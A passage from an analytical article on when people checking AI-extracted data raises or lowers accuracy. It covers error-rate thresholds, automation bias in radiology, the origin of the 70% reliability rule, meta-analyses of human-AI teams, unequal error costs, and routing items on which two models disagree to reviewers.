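| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% errors |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% errors |
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% errors |

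Explanations have the lowest threshold even though the people who read them missed the most errors. They hardly ever rejected a right answer, so their checking improved accuracy even when errors were fairly rare. But a low threshold only means that the review is better than none. By the same arithmetic, the whole article gives higher accuracy than explanations once more than about 18% of answers are wrong. Passages overtake explanations at about 26%, and would overtake the article only at about 49%.

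The 4.5% threshold depends heavily on the share of wrong answers the explanation group saw. If that share was 28% rather than 30%, the threshold would be nearly 8%, and if it was 32%, about 1%. The threshold for the article would move only between 10% and 12%.

Error rates in this range are realistic. GPT-5.2 got 6.5% of fields plainly wrong in the knee-surgery test. At that rate, reviewers who performed like the whole-article group would introduce more errors than they corrected.

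In the radiology experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, so accepting every suggestion would have given 70% accuracy. The very experienced radiologists were just above their threshold, with an overall accuracy of about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists reached about 62% and would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion.

The court tool fits the same pattern. If the students caught half of its mistakes, their review would help only when the error share was above about 5%. The tool's error share was 7%, so their review could have helped only a little.

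### When the extraction does more harm than good

The other comparison is with the same people working unaided. Let *g* be the number of percentage points by which the extraction raises their accuracy on items the software gets right, and *l* the number by which it lowers their accuracy on items the software gets wrong. The net gain is (1 − *e*)*g* − *el*, which is positive when

*e* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

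If wrong extractions do no harm, *l* is zero or negative and there is no upper limit, provided that right extractions help.

This calculation needs unaided accuracy on both kinds of item, which few studies report, but Jain and colleagues do. For their display of search results with quotations, *g* is 8 points and *l* is −2.5, so there is no upper limit on the error rate. If *l* were actually about 6 points, which their experiment can't rule out, the limit would be 57%.

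When participants also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, *g* was 14.7 points and *l* was about 16.5, which gives an error-rate limit of about 47%. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of the sentences, so the display should have helped slightly. It raised accuracy by 2.4 points, though that could be due to chance.

The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues gives a similar limit. The earlier estimates imply that right verdicts added about 13 points and wrong ones took away about 16, so the verdicts would stop helping once 46% of them were wrong. Half of the verdicts in the experiment were wrong, which is just over that limit.

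The formula can also compare two aids. In the Wikipedia experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read ChatGPT's explanations were 8 percentage points more accurate than those who read passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations were therefore the better aid only if ChatGPT was wrong on less than about 30% of claims.

Limits of 46% or 47% are well above the error shares of recent models on data fields, but they are averages over people, and *l* depends heavily on skill. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings lowered the scores of inexperienced readers by 40 points and those of moderately experienced readers by 13, but did not lower those of very experienced readers. If correct findings had raised each group's scores by 10 points (an invented figure), the upper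 limit would be 20% for inexperienced readers and 43% for moderately experienced ones, and there would be no limit for very experienced ones.

Software that is rarely wrong can bring a net benefit even if people do much worse on the items it gets wrong. The British screening readers' detection rate was 32 percentage points lower for cancers that their software had missed. Yet in the Swedish MASAI trial, which used a different system, AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, according to Sánchez. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

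Between the two thresholds, a person with the extraction does better than either the software or the person alone, but sometimes no such range exists. Dratsch and colleagues didn't measure unaided accuracy, but suppose that the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 65% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions, regardless of whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Right suggestions would then have raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 45, so the upper threshold would be 25%, below the lower threshold of 51%. Showing these radiologists the suggestions and letting them decide would never be best, because using the suggestions without review would be better at error rates up to 35% and hiding them would be better above that. For very experienced radiologists with the same unaided accuracy, review would be best at error rates from 28% to 47%.

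### Why the thresholds move

Each experiment measured its rates at only one error share, and people behave differently at others, so these thresholds are not forecasts. Reviewers become more willing to accept items as errors become rarer, so *k* rises and *c* falls.

The whole-article group had a sensitivity of about 2.0. If its members kept the same rates when only 5% of answers were wrong, their accuracy would be 90%, compared with 95% for accepting everything. If they instead set their threshold for suspicion to suit that error rate best, they would accept over 99% of right answers, catch about 30% of wrong ones, and reach an accuracy of about 96%. A reviewer who adjusted perfectly would always do at least as well as accepting everything, because that is one of the options. Review therefore lowers accuracy when people are more suspicious than the share of errors warrants, which can easily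 happen when they don't know that share.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes research in which people depended less on an automated aid as its reliability fell. Below about 75% reliability, though, they might keep depending on it even when they would do better to ignore it.

Practice also shifts the upper limit. The limit was about 47% in the second round of experiments for the reasoning and verdict that Jain and colleagues displayed. In the third round, participants had more practice, and a nearly identical display lowered their accuracy on the same sentences, so the limit must have fallen below 39.5%.

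The thresholds also depend on the type of error. Irons and colleagues measured catch rates using seeded false statements. If people with the whole article caught omissions at only half that rate, the lower threshold for omissions would be 20% instead of 11%.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

Discussions of automation often quote a rule that an aid must be right at least 70% of the time to be worth having. The figure comes from an informal meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon (2007). *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the figure and describes an attempt to reproduce it.

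Wickens and Dixon pooled 16 studies that compared an imperfect aid with no aid and gave enough detail to work out how often the aid was right. The people in each study also had to be able to see all the raw data that the aid used, and had to have experienced its errors or know that it made some.

Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from the studies. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because an aid was significantly better or worse than another version that already differed significantly from no aid. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

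A reliability of 70% is an error share of 30%, which gives an estimate of the upper threshold. If accuracy were the only outcome, this threshold would imply that a wrong alert reduces a person's accuracy about 2.3 times as much as a right one improves it.

A weakness of the scoring method is that a large effect in a small study could score 0, because significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the difference. Rein and colleagues instead measured the size of each difference in standard deviations. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, several of which had no properly comparable baseline, and added three others. Their line crossed zero at a reliability of 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in results.

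In their data, the crossing point also depends heavily on a few experiments. All nine comparisons in which an aid made people worse came from two studies by the same research group, with very similar tasks. Without those studies, the line would have no crossing point to estimate. Aids with nearly the same reliability could also have opposite effects. With an aid that was right 67% of the time, people in a visual search task did about three standard deviations better than without it. With aids that were right 64% of the time, people operating unmanned aircraft did 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations worse.

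There are further reasons not to apply the figure to text. Most of the aids gave alerts, and their reliability includes the times they correctly gave none. In one detection experiment, the aid was right 95% of the time, but only 40% of its alerts were genuine. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the system they wanted to assess, which warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close. Its reliability was above the 65% criterion if they counted every pair of aircraft for which it correctly gave no warning, and below it if they counted none of those pairs. Tables of extracted data can have a similar problem if "not reported" is the right answer for many cells, because software that often leaves cells blank will look reliable.

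In many of these experiments, people also had several tasks at once, and some comparisons measured speed instead of accuracy. Participants could see the raw data on the display, whereas a reviewer has to open a document and find the page. The 70% rule summarises a small set of monitoring experiments, and the thresholds calculated above for judgements about text differ from it and from each other.

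### Can a team beat its better member?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone in that experiment, the people or the AI.

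A person working with AI beats both the AI alone and the person alone exactly when the error rate falls between the two thresholds, since "AI alone" means accepting every output and "person alone" means working unaided. The average experiment therefore fell outside that range, usually on the side where people would have done better to accept the AI's output. The combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was stronger, and beat both by 0.46 when the person was stronger.

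One study in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, yet adding human review lowered accuracy by 4 points in the first and raised it by 17 in the second. So there is no single error rate at which review stops helping. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, which is plausible, though their data don't test it.

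Relying too little on an aid can cause the shortfall, as can relying too much. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid with a sensitivity of 3, which would be right about 93% of the time on evenly split cases if it had no bias. They performed close to the least efficient of the researchers' comparison models, and they combined their judgement with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

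About 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, and most of the AI systems were older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two did better alone. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone.

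In the 2024 analysis, providing explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, AI assistance improved people's performance more when it came with explanations, but studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. Combinations of people and AI also did better in the 2026 analysis when each handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance.

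The comparison with the better partner is a little harsh, because choosing that partner after seeing the results gives it the benefit of any luck. The averages also hide very large differences between experiments. And this comparison isn't always the relevant one. A court can't let software decide cases, so it may care most about whether its staff judge better with the tool than without it. A team filling in tables for a review could use the AI alone, so its members' work is wasted if the combined result is worse than the AI's own.

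### When mistakes have different costs

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, but a court that wrongly approves a debt claim may take money out of someone's wages, while a court that wrongly rejects one may only oblige the company to supply a record again. Let *M* be the cost of missing an error, *R* the cost of rejecting a right extraction, and *t* the cost of the check itself. Review is worth doing when

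*ecM* > (1 − *e*)(1 − *k*)*R* + *t*

The earlier threshold assumes that checking is free and that the two mistakes are equally bad. If missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct item, the threshold falls from 11% to 1.2% for the whole article, from 16% to 1.9% for passages, and from 4.5% to 0.5% for explanations. The error rate above which the article works better than explanations falls from 18% to about 2%. An organisation that cares mainly about missed errors should therefore avoid explanations even if its software is quite accurate.

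Checking time pulls the other way. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong and that a reviewer who rejects a right answer spends five minutes extracting it again. Using the rates and times from the experiment by Irons and colleagues, checking against the whole article is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than about 33 minutes of work later. With explanations, the figure is about 25 minutes. Above about 41 minutes, the article is the better choice despite taking longer. (The published times cover only correct judgements, so these figures are rough.)

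Different kinds of error also deserve different weights. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, describe a test in which models invented outcome values instead of reporting them as missing, at a rate of 5.2%. When a paper didn't state the information, the share of answers that the models could reproduce fell from 94.1% to 77.2%. When researchers pool the results of several trials, an invented outcome enters the calculation and can change the estimated effect of a treatment. Missing values often just make the estimate less precise, but they can do as much damage as invented ones if the software tends to miss unfavourable results.

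A weighted threshold should therefore use separate values of *e*, *c* and *M* for each kind of error. A team could reasonably decide to check every outcome value but not journal names.

### Sending reviewers only the doubtful items

When the overall error share is below the lower threshold, an organisation can still make review worthwhile by sending people only the items most likely to be wrong, which raises the error share among the items they see. The AI used by Jain and colleagues was wrong on 12% of all sentences but on nearly 40% of those sent to people because its confidence scores were low.

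Such routing works only if people struggle less than the AI with the same items. In that experiment, people's accuracy also fell on the uncertain sentences, but much less than the AI's.

Another way to find doubtful items is to have two models extract the same data and send reviewers the answers on which they disagree. Gong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-turbo and Claude-3-Opus, both from 2024 or earlier. When the two models agreed, 94% of their answers were right. Requiring agreement also cut invented content from about 2.5% of answers to 0.25%.

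Agreement removed nearly all the inventions, presumably because two models are unlikely to invent the same number. But about 6% of the agreed answers were still wrong, and hardly any of those can have been inventions. They may well have been omissions, since two models that both miss a figure will agree that the paper doesn't report it.

An invented example shows how much such shared errors matter. Two models extract the same 1,000 items, and each gets 100 wrong. An organisation uses the first model's answers and has people check only the items on which the models disagree. These reviewers have the same *k* and *c* as the whole-article group. When both models get an item wrong, they always give the same wrong answer.

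| Overlap between the models' errors | Items reviewed | Error share among them | Errors nobody reviews | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 180 | 50% | 10 | 958 |
| Half of each model's errors shared | 100 | 50% | 50 | 932 |
| All errors shared | 0 | n/a | 100 | 900 |

If people reviewed all 1,000 items with the same rates, only 891 answers would end up right, fewer than the 900 the first model got right. At 45.8 seconds per item, that review would take nearly 13 hours. Reviewing only the 100 items on which the models disagree would take about an hour and a quarter and give a much better result. But if the models share all their errors, they never disagree, so reviewers don't see any of the errors.

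The middle row is probably closest to reality. Its agreed answers are wrong 5.6% of the time, close to the 6% in the test Gong and colleagues report. The study of more than 350 models also found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

The gains in the example are somewhat optimistic, because items on which two models disagree are probably harder for people too. Selecting these disputed items also raises the error share to 50%, above the upper threshold of about 47% for displays that show the AI's reasoning and verdict. Reviewers may therefore do better with the source passages and no verdict. Another option is to show both models' answers, so that reviewers at least know one of them must be wrong.

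*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of the problem, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. A second agent, built on a different family of models, audited a random sample. The two agreed well, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families may make similar errors, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. They also checked 30 papers themselves at each stage, as what they call a sanity check.

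A random sample of agreed items is the only way to estimate how many shared errors remain, but it needs more care than ordinary review. In the middle row of the table, 100 randomly chosen agreed items would contain five or six errors. Reviewers who performed like the whole-article group would catch about four of them and reject about nine correct answers. If the organisation counted every rejection as an error, it would conclude that 13% of its agreed answers were wrong, more than twice the true figure. Someone therefore has to check each rejected item against the source before counting it as an error, and a second reader has to look for errors that the first one accepted.
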